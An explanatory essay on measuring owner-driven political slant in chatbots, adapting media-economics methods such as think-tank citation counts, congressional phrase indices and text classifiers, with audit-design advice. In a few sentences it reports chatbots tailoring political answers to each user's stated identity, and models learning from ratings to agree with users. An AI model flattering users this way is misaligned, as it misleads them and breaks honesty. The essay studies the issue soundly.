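# Measuring owner-driven political slant in chatbots with tools from media economics

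## What owner-driven slant is and how a chatbot could acquire it

Political slant is a tendency of text to favour one political side through its wording, choice of facts or stated positions. For about two decades, economists have measured the slant of newspapers and television news and tried to work out how much of it comes from owners, audiences and journalists. The same questions now apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A fairly small number of people at each company can change how its chatbot talks about politics. One of them, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has said publicly what he wants changed.

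Owner-driven slant is the part of a product's slant that would disappear if a neutral owner ran the same product with the same available data and the same users. Nobody can observe the neutral owner's version, so owner-driven slant has to be estimated.

### Slant and its benchmarks

After American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003, Fox News reported that they had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight. The *New York Times* reported that "as many as 54" had died, and added that Iraqis disputed the toll and were angry. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the local hospital were civilians', including a child's. All three accounts could be true, but they leave very different impressions.

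Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, use this example to build a definition. Treat an outlet as a rule that turns the facts it gathers into a report. Now take a reader who thinks the outlet follows rule A, and let the outlet switch to rule B without telling her. If her beliefs tend to move right as a result, B is to the right of A. More exactly, let μ be the probability she gives, after reading, to the state of the world that favours the right. B is to the right of A if, for every threshold x, the chance that μ exceeds x is at least as high under B as under A, while she goes on reading the reports as if A were in force. (The two rules must also draw on the same set of possible reports and rank them the same way.)

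That definition is entirely comparative. Only what the three economists call distortion has a zero point, because a report can be checked against the facts. Most slant is probably filtering, the choice of which true facts to print and how to summarise them, and no rule for making those choices counts as unslanted. For example, an editor who endorses each party equally often is in the middle, but that does not make the editor unslanted.

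Every slant score needs a named benchmark. Groseclose and Milyo's *A Measure of Media Bias* used the average member of Congress. It compared the think tanks that news outlets cited with those that legislators cited, and placed all but two of its outlets to the left of that average. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) also drew on the language of Congress, but Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index can only compare newspapers with one another, not with "true" reporting. For AI products, the benchmark is often a rival product. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, with Wikipedia. It found that 89 percent of Republican politicians' biographies read further right on Grokipedia, compared with 53 percent of Democrats'. A reader who thinks Wikipedia is left of centre will see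 the Republican figure as a correction, and the comparison cannot show whether that reader is right.

User judgment is another possible benchmark. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall describes a study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer that showed chatbot answers to a representative sample of Americans and asked whether the answers slanted and in which direction. In the late summer of 2025, respondents placed every major model except Gemini noticeably to the left, with Grok furthest left. The benchmark here is the American public, and a French sample might well have placed the same answers elsewhere.

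Even whether one chatbot appears to the left of another can depend on the language and questionnaire used to test them. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the same 62-statement questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five changed order between English and another language, though some of those models were close together to begin with. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an audit of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank Brookings, Grok had moved clearly to the right on one political quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on another.

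### Who counts as the owner

The owner is the person or body with the power to decide how an outlet or chatbot behaves, whether that power comes from shares, office or law.

Ownership through shares can be traced with a standard procedure. In *Who Owns the Media?*, Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues (2003) traced the owners of the largest newspapers and television stations in 97 countries by following voting rights rather than dividends. They found the largest holder of votes in each company, then the largest holder of votes in that holder, and so on up the chain. The ultimate owner is whoever controls the most votes at the top, provided that every link is at least 20 percent. Someone with 25 percent of the votes in a firm that has 30 percent of the votes in a newspaper therefore controls the newspaper. If nobody reaches 20 percent, the company counts as widely held, which was true of only 4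 percent of the media firms they examined.

A company that makes a chatbot may be widely held, meaning that no single shareholder controls it. Its chief executive may own few shares but can still order new instructions for the chatbot at any time, so a study that aims to explain slant should treat the chief executive as the owner.

States can hold the same power without owning shares. The Singaporean government must by law approve who holds the special shares in Singapore Press Holdings, which carry 200 votes each, and the Saudi government approves newspaper editors and can dismiss them. Djankov and colleagues still classified such papers by their shareholders, and acknowledged that this understates the state's influence. Under the definition used for owner-driven slant, a government that can veto editors counts as an owner, as does the family that holds the stock. Ownership alone does not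 show that anyone is using the power. Djankov and colleagues classified both the BBC and Myanmar's main television station as state-owned, although the BBC's charter has safeguards against interference and a ministry runs the Burmese station directly.

### Supply and demand

Economists divide the causes of media slant into demand and supply. Slant comes from demand when outlets sell readers the agreeable news they want, and from supply when someone involved in making the news wants to influence what the audience believes or does.

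The owner's part in this fits in one line. In the model that Gentzkow and colleagues set out, an owner with political aims chooses the amount of slant that maximises

α × (share of the public that acts as the owner wishes) + ρ × (share of the public that reads the outlet).

Here α measures how much the owner cares about politics, and ρ is advertising revenue per reader. In the simplest version, readers are centrist and want accurate news, so slant drives some of them away. An owner with α = 0 therefore chooses no slant. Slant grows with α and shrinks with ρ, but never reaches the maximum, because readers would then know the outlet was worthless and would not be persuaded by it.

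In this model, a little filtering, or selective reporting, barely reduces the accuracy of what readers learn, so a monopolist with any political interest will do some of it. Distortion, or false reporting, reduces accuracy from the first false report, and only an owner who cares a lot about politics and little about revenue will do it. If chatbot owners face anything like these incentives, a test that only catches false statements will miss most of the slant they introduce.

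In the model, readers know how slanted each outlet is, and competition between two outlets reduces slant to zero even if their owners share the same politics. This is because either outlet could take the whole audience by being slightly less slanted than the other. Competition may reduce slant less among chatbots, because users mostly don't know how slanted each one is. As Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, a Spanish speaker cannot see what the same product tells English speakers, and people do not leave or protest over a difference they can't see.

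People other than owners can also supply slant. *Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004) traces it to journalists' career ambitions, and a later version of the argument explains that an owner who cares only about money might tolerate slant because journalists accept lower pay in exchange for latitude. The engineers and raters who shape a chatbot could make the same trade with their employer. Advertisers also influence coverage, and *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that groups worth more to advertisers get more of it. Politicians can apply pressure as customers, as the Trump administration did with an executive order limiting federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality". A profit-seeking owner with no politics would also accommodate a large customer, so slant from that source is supply-side but not owner-driven.

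On the demand side, readers can have good reason to want news that agrees with them. A right-leaning reader who uses an outlet as an adviser is better served by one that judges the news roughly as she would. Other readers enjoy hearing that they were right. Competition can then lead outlets to adopt different slants, each serving its own half of the public. Among American newspapers, readers' politics explained far more of the variation in slant than the owner's identity did.

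Whether chatbot users want the same thing is less clear. In the survey that Hall describes, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. But survey ratings don't show which product people would choose and keep using. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with them, and that models learn from these ratings to agree with users.

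Unlike a printed newspaper, a chatbot can also slant its answers differently for each reader. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking their question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took the side of whoever was asking, while Grok accommodated only conservatives. Averaging GPT's answers over a balanced set of users could therefore show a slant near zero, even though hardly anyone in the experiment got a neutral reply.

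### Where politics can enter a chatbot

A newspaper's slant passes through reporters and editors. A chatbot's passes through a longer series of steps, and different people control them.

| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Data teams choose and filter it; the rest of the world writes it | Public web collections, seldom the company's own selection |
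| Example answers and ratings | Managers write the guidelines; hired raters apply them | Very little, unless the company releases the model from before and after |
| Written rules for behaviour | Senior staff | The text, if the company publishes it, but not how training enforces it |
| System prompt | Anyone with authority to edit it, up to the owner | The text, if the company publishes it or a user extracts it |
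| Retrieval | Product staff choose the search engine and sources; publishers supply the pages | The citations, but not the ranking behind them |
| Filters on questions and answers | Product, legal and safety staff | The refusal, but not its cause |

Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The model can pick up political slant from that collection. Brookings partly blames the leftward tilt of mainstream chatbots on the weight of Reddit and Wikipedia in their training data. Governments also write some of this text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million articles from state media, puts the state's share of all web text in Uyghur at up to 17.8 percent. A state can therefore influence a chatbot it does not control, and any owner who trained on that text would inherit the effect.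 But the company chooses what to filter out, so the definition of owner-driven slant holds fixed the data *available* to the company and lets its selection vary.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Staff first show it prompts paired with good answers, and Timoneda reports that as few as 1,000 pairs can be enough to teach a model to follow instructions it has never seen. Then raters rank several answers to the same prompt, and the company trains a second model to predict their rankings and trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. The sets of examples are tiny compared with the pretraining text, so an owner can change the assistant's politics fairly cheaply. Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings audit. But when asked the same question three times, Arya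 changed its answer on 42.5 percent of the questions.

Written rules define a good political answer for raters and models. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Somebody has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion, and political views can strongly influence that decision without being obvious. Raters then apply the rules together with their own judgment.

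The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. Changing it takes no retraining, so it is the natural tool for an owner who wants quick results. The best-known case is xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in 2025.

A chatbot that uses retrieval searches the web or a platform before it answers, and it can pick up slant from the pages it finds. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when people ask in a country's own language, 16.7 percent of AI systems' citations to that country's outlets go to state-controlled media, compared with 6 percent when they ask in English. But an owner who controls a chatbot's sources does not necessarily control the slant of its answers. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets in the Brookings audit and still scored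 left of centre on both quizzes.

The last step is filtering. A classifier can block a question before it reaches the model, and another program can alter an answer before the user sees it. Timoneda cites an earlier finding that Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Such refusals are a form of selection, so any measure of slant should include them. They are hard to trace to a filter, because a model trained to refuse looks the same from outside. More generally, companies disclose only part of the process, and Timoneda concludes that an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a given answer.

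### The quantity to estimate

Write S for the slant score of a chatbot. It depends on the owner, on the data available and on the users. Then

owner-driven slant = S(actual owner, data, users) − S(neutral owner, same data, same users).

The subtraction removes the need to agree on where zero is, provided both terms use the same scale and benchmark. Two people who disagree about whether Wikipedia is centrist can still agree on the difference, but they must agree on the instrument and the language.

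A neutral owner (α = 0) runs the product as a business and has no stake in which side wins. Gentzkow and Shapiro used a similar benchmark for newspapers when they estimated the slant that would have earned each paper the most money and compared it with the paper's actual slant. A neutral owner's chatbot might not score zero, because it would still carry the lean of its training text and whatever its users reward.

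Two hypothetical chatbots, Alder and Birch, both score 20 points to the right of the average legislator. Alder's company trained it on the press of a country where most newspapers lean right, its users like the result, and its owner never thinks about politics. Alder would score the same under a neutral owner, so its owner-driven slant is zero. Birch would have scored 10 points to the left under a neutral owner, but its owner told the raters to mark down criticism of his party and rewrote the system prompt, so its owner-driven slant is 30 points. An audit that reported only the two scores would not show this difference.

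A chatbot's measured slant can even be in the opposite direction from its owner's influence. If a chatbot scores 20 points left but would have scored 30 points left under a neutral owner, its owner has moved it 10 points to the right. This may explain why Americans in the survey judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models while Musk was campaigning against "woke" AI. His efforts may also have had no effect by then, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

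Owner-driven slant can arise without an order from the owner. Djankov and colleagues report that Malaysian newspapers had to renew their licences every year, editors who published critical views came under pressure to resign, and self-censorship became normal. Staff at an AI company can similarly guess what the owner would like. Owner direction, meaning a deliberate act such as rewriting the system prompt, is easier to prove because it sometimes leaves a document.

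The weak point of this subtraction is the neutral owner. An owner who cares only about the business still has to filter the text and write guidelines for raters, and several sets of choices might earn about the same money but produce different slants. The neutral slant being subtracted is therefore better treated as a range than as a single value, and a small gap between a chatbot and its supposed neutral version is poor evidence for or against owner-driven slant. In practice, researchers need a stand-in for the neutral version, usually other companies' products. Koch and Posztos had none, and they say they cannot tell whether another company's model would have written the politicians' biographies the same way.

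## How economists turn text into a slant score

To estimate how far an owner has shifted a chatbot's politics, a researcher first needs to score the slant of its text. One common way is to compare the text with the speech of politicians, whose votes show roughly where they stand. Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *The Balanced US Press*, name two prominent papers that do this for news outlets: Groseclose and Milyo's, which counts citations of think tanks, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's, which counts phrases. Either method would work on chatbot answers with little change, though some of its weaknesses would get worse.

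### Counting think-tank citations

Suppose there were only two think tanks, and the *New York Times* cited the first twice as often as the second. Groseclose and Milyo would look for a member of Congress who cites them in the same ratio and give the newspaper that member's score from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA). The ADA is a liberal lobby group that rates legislators' votes from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for more liberal records.

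Researchers don't have to judge whether a think tank is left-wing or right-wing, because they can use the scores of the legislators who cite it. Those who cited the conservative Heritage Foundation had an average score of 20.0, compared with 53.3 for the Brookings Institution and 80.3 for the Economic Policy Institute. This method occasionally misplaces a group. The American Civil Liberties Union scored 49.8, almost exactly in the centre, because conservatives liked to cite its opposition to a campaign finance bill. Senator Mitch McConnell alone accounted for more than an eighth of its citations in Congress, and without him its average was 55.9.

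With dozens of think tanks, there is no single ratio to match, so Groseclose and Milyo fitted a model of the choice. A legislator i with ADA score x_i gets this much benefit from citing think tank j:

a_j + b_j x_i + a random term.

Here a_j covers reasons for citing the think tank that have nothing to do with ideology, such as a reputation for good research, and b_j measures how much more attractive it becomes as the speaker gets more liberal. Given the kind of random term they assume, the probability that the legislator picks think tank j is

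exp(a_j + b_j x_i) / Σ_k exp(a_k + b_k x_i).

The same formula applies to a news outlet, with its unknown score c in place of x_i. A computer finds the values of a, b and c that make the actual citations most likely. The estimated b is 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute and 0.038 for Brookings. Going from the average Republican in Congress (16.1) to the average Democrat (84.3) therefore multiplies the odds of citing Brookings rather than the American Enterprise Institute by e^(0.012 × 68.2), or about 2.3.

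Research assistants collected the citations by hand, and supporters of Al Gore and of George W. Bush each coded about half. They left out cases where the speaker cited a think tank only to criticise it or gave it a label such as "conservative". They also skipped editorials, partly because opinion writers quote think tanks sarcastically, and a coder who missed the sarcasm would record the citation as favourable.

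Groseclose and Milyo put the average American voter at 50.1. The *New York Times* and *CBS Evening News* both scored 73.7, about the same as Senator Joe Lieberman. *USA Today* scored 63.4, Fox News' *Special Report* 39.7 and the *Washington Times* 35.4. The news pages of the *Wall Street Journal* had the strangest result, 85.1, which is slightly more liberal than the average Democrat in Congress. The Drudge Report, a conservative website, scored 60.4, but only five of its 311 citations were in reports Matt Drudge had written himself. The rest were in articles he linked to on other sites. A chatbot that searches the web would raise the same problem, since its citations partly reflect the pages it finds.

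The method's weak point is that it gives legislators and journalists the same a_j, which assumes that, ideology aside, both groups have the same reasons for citing a think tank. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives several reasons to doubt this. Reporters may have more use for technical experts than politicians do. A reporter with a question about the budget might call the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and see no need for a conservative reply. If more of the recognised experts work at left-of-centre groups, a reporter with no political leaning would get a liberal score. Heritage also works hard to influence legislators, and the more it succeeds, the more liberal the press looks by comparison.

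Nyhan also questions the periods sampled. The congressional citations cover ten years, but the *Wall Street Journal* citations cover four months of 2002, and the *New York Times* citations cover less than a year, mostly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Reporters were constantly quoting Bush administration officials at the time. A story that balanced an official with someone from Amnesty International would have added a left-of-centre citation without a right-of-centre one to offset it.

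Groseclose and Milyo anticipated the objection about expertise. They reply that it holds only if journalists care more about quality than legislators do and the liberal groups have more of it. If the conservative groups had the better scholars, the error would be in the opposite direction. When they added measures of how scholarly each group was, the average outlet's score moved by less than three points. But these measures included closed membership and job titles such as "fellow", and Nyhan points out that they put the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation.

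Groseclose later defended the scores by pointing out that they agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's, but this agreement is weak evidence. Only six outlets appear in both studies, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.36. Dropping only the *Wall Street Journal* raises it to 0.94, and dropping only the *Washington Times* lowers it to −0.90.

I think most of these objections do more damage to the levels than to the ranking.

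If reporters everywhere prefer technical experts, every outlet's score shifts left by a similar amount, and the *New York Times* stays to the left of Fox News. The mismatched dates are more serious because they affect only some outlets. Citation scores for chatbots would have similar limits. A search engine ranks pages by criteria that legislators don't use, so the scores might order chatbots from left to right but could not show whether any of them is to the left or right of Congress.

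### Choosing a thousand phrases

The federal estate tax is a tax on the assets of people who have died. Its conservative opponents coined the name "death tax," and a senior Republican staffer described training members of Congress to say it. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

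The same thing happened with President Bush's plan for Social Security, the public pension system. The Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". In a presentation of their work, Gentzkow and Shapiro report that Republicans used "personal account" 184 times and Democrats used it 48 times, while Republicans used "private account" 5 times and Democrats used it 542 times. Newspapers differed in the same way. On June 23, 2005, a *Washington Post* headline referred to "Bush's private accounts", while one in the *Washington Times* referred to "funding for personal accounts".

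Gentzkow and Shapiro drew such phrases from the full 2005 *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of debates, rather than choosing them by hand. They removed very common words and reduced the rest to their roots, so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as one phrase. They then counted how often each party used every two-word and three-word phrase. Using a database of newspapers, they dropped phrases that rarely appear in headlines, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and very common ones, such as "third quarter".

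To rank the remaining phrases, they used a chi-squared statistic, which measures how strongly the counts contradict the idea that both parties use a phrase equally often. Let f_R and f_D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and let g_R and g_D be their uses of all other phrases of the same length. Then

χ² = (f_R g_D − f_D g_R)² / [(f_R + f_D)(f_R + g_R)(f_D + g_D)(g_R + g_D)].

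The textbook version of chi-squared also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which doesn't change the ranking. The numerator is zero when the phrase makes up the same share of each party's speech. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have put a phrase at the top of the list if one Republican said it once and no Democrat did. Chi-squared gives such phrases a low value because a single use is weak evidence.

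Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-ranked phrases of each length. The most Republican two-word phrases were "stem cell", "natural gas" and "death tax", and the most Democratic were "private accounts", "trade agreement" and "American people".

### From phrases to a score

The next step is to work out how the use of each phrase changes with a legislator's politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured a legislator's ideology, y, by Bush's share of the two-party vote in the legislator's district or state in 2004. For each phrase p, they calculated its share of all the legislator's uses of the thousand phrases, f_pc, and ran a regression across legislators:

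f_pc = a_p + b_p y_c + error.

The intercept a_p is the predicted share when y is zero. The slope b_p is how much the predicted share changes as y goes from zero to one, so it is positive for Republican phrases and negative for Democratic ones.

For a newspaper n, the phrase shares f_pn are known and the ideology is not. The score is the value of y that fits all thousand phrases best:

score = Σ b_p (f_pn − a_p) / Σ b_p².

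The steeper a phrase's slope, the more it affects the score, and a phrase with a slope of zero has no effect. The score estimates how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

This example uses two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax". For simplicity, it pools each party's speech and sets y to 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans. Democrats used the two phrases 230 times, and 35 of those uses were "death tax", a share of 0.152. Republicans used them 411 times, and 365 were "death tax", a share of 0.888. For "death tax", a is the Democratic share, 0.152, and b is the Republican share minus the Democratic share, 0.888 − 0.152 = 0.736. For "estate tax", a = 0.848 and b = −0.736.

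In 2005, the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so its share for "death tax" was 1/14.7, or 0.068. Its score is

[0.736 × (0.068 − 0.152) − 0.736 × (0.932 − 0.848)] / (2 × 0.736²) = −0.11.

The *Washington Times* used "estate tax" only 1.3 times as often, which gives a share of 1/2.3, or 0.435, and a score of 0.38.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a chatbot many questions about taxing what people leave to their heirs, without using "estate tax" or "death tax" because chatbots may repeat a user's wording. The answers contain "estate tax" 80 times and "death tax" 20 times. The share for "death tax" is therefore 0.2, and the score is (0.2 − 0.152) / 0.736, or about 0.065.

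| Text | "Death tax" as a share of both phrases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 0.068 | −0.11 |
| Democrats in Congress | 0.152 | 0 |
| Invented chatbot | 0.200 | 0.06 |
| *Washington Times* | 0.435 | 0.38 |
| Republicans in Congress | 0.888 | 1 |

On this one issue, the chatbot's wording is close to that of a Democrat in Congress. The *Post*'s negative score means only that it used "death tax" even less than Democrats did, perhaps because Democrats sometimes repeat the phrase when arguing with Republicans.

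With only a hundred uses, the 95 percent margin of error on the chatbot's score would be about 0.11 either way, even if each use were independent of the others. That is too wide to tell which side of the average Democrat the chatbot is on. The real index uses far more data, since the average newspaper used the thousand phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005. Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 newspapers and used the scores to estimate how much readers and owners affect slant. The comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia reuses congressional phrases in a similar way.

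### How accurate the index is

Legislators' ideology is known, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could score legislators by their phrases and check the scores against it. The correlation was 0.61, which means that ideology accounts for 37 percent (0.61 squared) of the variation in scores and the rest is noise. They suggest assuming the same proportion for newspapers. That may overstate the index's accuracy a little, because they tested it on the same legislators they had used to build it.

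They also compared the index with readers' ratings of newspapers on a website called Mondo Times, and the correlation was 0.40. A perfect match was unlikely because most papers had only a few ratings and readers were judging the opinion pages as well as the news.

A correlation of 0.61 is too weak to rank individual newspapers reliably but strong enough to find patterns across many of them. If scores and true slant follow a joint bell curve, the index would put two randomly chosen newspapers in the right order about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With more than 400 newspapers, these errors largely average out, so a researcher can still detect that papers in Republican areas lean further right. A study of chatbots can average out much less of the error because there are only a few major ones.

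Researchers can collect as many chatbot answers as they can pay for, which reduces the noise from having too little text. But more text does not help when a phrase means something different in the text being scored than in the text used to build the score. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from one phrase, "African American", which in Congress is a strong sign of a liberal speaker.

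### Why small samples exaggerate differences

Researchers often want to know how much two sets of text differ, such as a chatbot's answers before and after an update. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, developed a method for this and applied it to speeches in Congress since 1873. They define partisanship as how well a listener can infer the speaker's party from a single phrase. The listener initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat, then hears one phrase. Partisanship is the probability the listener then assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party. It is 0.5 if the parties talk identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

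Let q_j^R and q_j^D be the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase j. After hearing it, the listener believes that the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρ_j = q_j^R / (q_j^R + q_j^D),

and partisanship is

π = ½ Σ q_j^R ρ_j + ½ Σ q_j^D (1 − ρ_j).

If "death tax" and "estate tax" were the only phrases in the language, the 2005 counts would give ρ = 0.85 for "death tax", ρ = 0.12 for "estate tax", and π = 0.77.

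Putting the observed shares directly into the formula for π gives an estimate that is too high, sometimes by a huge amount. Suppose the parties talk in exactly the same way, but the vocabulary is so large that each phrase turns up only once. Every phrase then seems to belong entirely to the party that said it, and the estimate is 1, although the true value is 0.5. If each phrase turns up twice, the same party will say it both times in about half the cases, and the estimate averages 0.75. When two parties talk the same amount and in the same way, phrases that occur n times give an average estimate of about ½ + 1/(2n).

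The 2019 study covers 508,352 different phrases used in Congress, and 99 percent of them occur fewer than 200 times in any one session.

 Even after discarding that 99 percent, Gentzkow and colleagues found a significant bias that changed over time.

Their simpler correction judges which party a senator's phrases indicate by using only what everyone else said. A phrase that only one senator uses therefore no longer counts as evidence about that senator's party. The correction they prefer fits a model in which every phrase has its own party effect, with a penalty for each effect that differs from zero. A phrase that three Republicans and no Democrats happened to say gets an effect of zero, because the evidence is too weak to justify the penalty. This model also adjusts for characteristics such as the speaker's state and gender, so that regional expressions are not mistaken for partisan ones.

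To check the results, they assigned speakers to parties at random and reran the analysis. An unbiased method should then give 0.5. The obvious method gave much higher values, which rose and fell over the decades in step with its estimates for the real parties, so those estimates mostly reflected the method's bias. They implied that speech was more partisan in the distant past than it is now. Both corrected methods stayed close to 0.5 on the random data and gave a very different history with the real parties. After hearing a one-minute speech, a listener would, on average, assign the speaker's true party a probability of 54 percent in the 1870s, 57 percent in 1990 and 73 percent by 2008.

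Researchers can easily apply the random check to chatbots. Suppose a researcher has 300 answers from before an update and 300 from after. Most phrases will occur only a few times, so the obvious method will find a large difference even if the company changed nothing. The researcher can shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Answers to the same question share much of their wording, so the leave-out correction should drop all the answers to a question at once, rather than one answer at a time.

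### What phrase counts miss

Phrase counts include phrases that a writer is only quoting or attributing to someone else. In a sample that Gentzkow and Shapiro checked, 10 percent of newspapers' uses of partisan phrases were inside quotations, but for "death tax" the figure was 36 percent. This could be a serious problem with chatbots, which often describe what each side thinks. Suppose a chatbot always writes "the estate tax, which opponents call the death tax". It uses each phrase equally often, so its share for "death tax" is 0.5 and its two-phrase score is 0.47. That score is to the right of the *Washington Times*, even though most people would consider the sentence neutral.

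Negation causes similar errors. "There is no such thing as a death tax" counts as a use of "death tax". Groseclose and Milyo's assistants read each citation and could throw out the hostile ones, but a program that counts phrases includes hostile uses with the rest.

The choice of topic also affects the score. "Stem cell" and "natural gas" top the Republican list because Republicans raised those subjects more in 2005, and it is hard to write about either subject without using those phrases. Counting topic choice is partly reasonable for a newspaper, because editors decide what to cover and can slant that decision. But a chatbot's users usually choose the subject, so an audit with many questions about energy could make every chatbot look Republican. Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases in Congress into 22 topics and found that a speaker's word choice within a topic reveals much more about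 party than the choice of topic does. Scoring each topic separately, with the same questions for every chatbot, would therefore remove the problem while keeping most of the signal.

The partisan lean of a phrase can also change over time. "American people" was one of the most Democratic phrases in 2005, but by 2015–16 it was among the most Republican, with Republicans using it about 60 percent more often. "Minimum wage" was a Republican phrase in 1987–88 and a Democratic one in 2005. A researcher who scored a current chatbot with the 2005 list would count some phrases for the wrong party.

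Finally, text can be slanted without using any partisan phrases. Groseclose and Milyo mention a *Washington Times* report that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses in three states. The report was accurate but didn't mention that this was a tiny part of the federal budget. None of the other outlets they studied mentioned the opera houses. A phrase list would probably miss this kind of filtering.

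### Classifiers that read the whole text

A newer approach is to train a language model to recognise slant from whole articles. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, did this with RoBERTa, a model that interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. They trained it on news articles that politicians had shared on Twitter, each labelled with the politician's party. On articles held back from training, the model identified the correct party 82 percent of the time, averaged over the two parties.

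They then compared RoBERTa with a phrase-based classifier that followed the 2019 method and was trained on the same articles. They tested both on political news stories that people had rated for slant without knowing the outlet. RoBERTa's ranking was closer to the human ranking. When the researchers split the stories into a left half and a right half, RoBERTa put more than 70 percent of the clearly partisan ones on the correct side.

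A model like this can in principle learn to distinguish "opponents call it the death tax" from "the death tax". The comparison shows that it does better overall, but not how much of the improvement comes from handling quotation or negation. The labels can also mislead the model. Democrats are likely to share an accurate story about a Republican scandal, so the model may learn to treat such stories as left-leaning, however fairly the reporter wrote them.

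Classifiers can also pick up clues that have nothing to do with slant. If Democrats share many articles from one newspaper, the model might learn to recognise that newspaper's style. To test for this, Boxell and colleagues trained versions of the model without any articles from the outlets used to test them. Accuracy was 76.9 percent, compared with 83.1 percent when the same outlets could appear in both the training and test sets, although the gap could be due to chance. A classifier trained on news has no chatbot answers in its training data, and these differ from news articles in format and tone as well as source. Its accuracy on them could therefore be well below 76.9 percent. Researchers can check this by having people rate a sample of the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

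Phrase scores remain easier to check than classifier scores. Gentzkow and Shapiro could trace the *Chicago Defender*'s absurd score to two words, but a score from a classifier with more than a hundred million parameters can't be explained so simply. Researchers could catch some of each method's errors by running both on the same answers and reading the answers on which they disagree.

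## Taking a slant reading from a chatbot

Phrase counts and classifiers need text to analyze. A newspaper prints the same stories for every reader, so a researcher can download a year of them. A chatbot writes a new answer to each prompt, so an auditor, meaning someone who tests a chatbot from outside with a fixed set of questions or tasks, has to generate the text before scoring it. The auditor's choices in this process can change the score by more than the difference between two companies' chatbots.

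### How many prompts, and which ones

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, each from a differently worded prompt. A classifier trained on the passages for and against then placed each neutral passage between the two sides. About 88 percent of the variation in these placements was among neutral passages from the same combination of model, language and topic.

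Chatbots pick their words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero left the 88 percent figure unchanged, so Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the wording of the prompts. Classifier error probably also accounts for some of it, since the classifier was only moderately good at telling whether a single passage was for or against its subject.

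An auditor should therefore pay for new wordings before paying for repeats of old ones. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the score between wordings, and σ_r the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same wording. With P prompts and R answers to each, the standard error of the average score is

√(σ_w² / P + σ_r² / (P × R)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points across prompts (σ_w) and 10 points across repeats of the same prompt (σ_r), and the auditor can collect 100 answers. One prompt repeated 100 times gives a standard error of 20 points. Ten prompts repeated ten times each give 6.4, and 100 prompts asked once each give 2.2. A few repeats are still useful because they show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

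The prompts should also resemble what people type. IssueBench, a test set of writing tasks, inserts topics into templates such as "Write an essay about X". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templates with real prompts from public chat logs and with prompts a language model wrote using real ones as examples. Three people ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They put the real prompt first 39 percent of the time, the model-written one 36 percent and the template 25 percent.

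Chalkidis then gave the templates and the model-written prompts to two chatbots. The same chatbot got different stance scores on the same topic depending on which set it was given. The gap was clearest for prompts meant to be neutral, where the templates exaggerated the chatbot's lean in the direction of whatever phrase filled the slot. An auditor could therefore mistake the phrase's slant for the chatbot's. Real prompts avoid this problem but cover topics unevenly. For example, the chat logs contained only four prompts about the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, because most of the logs predate it.

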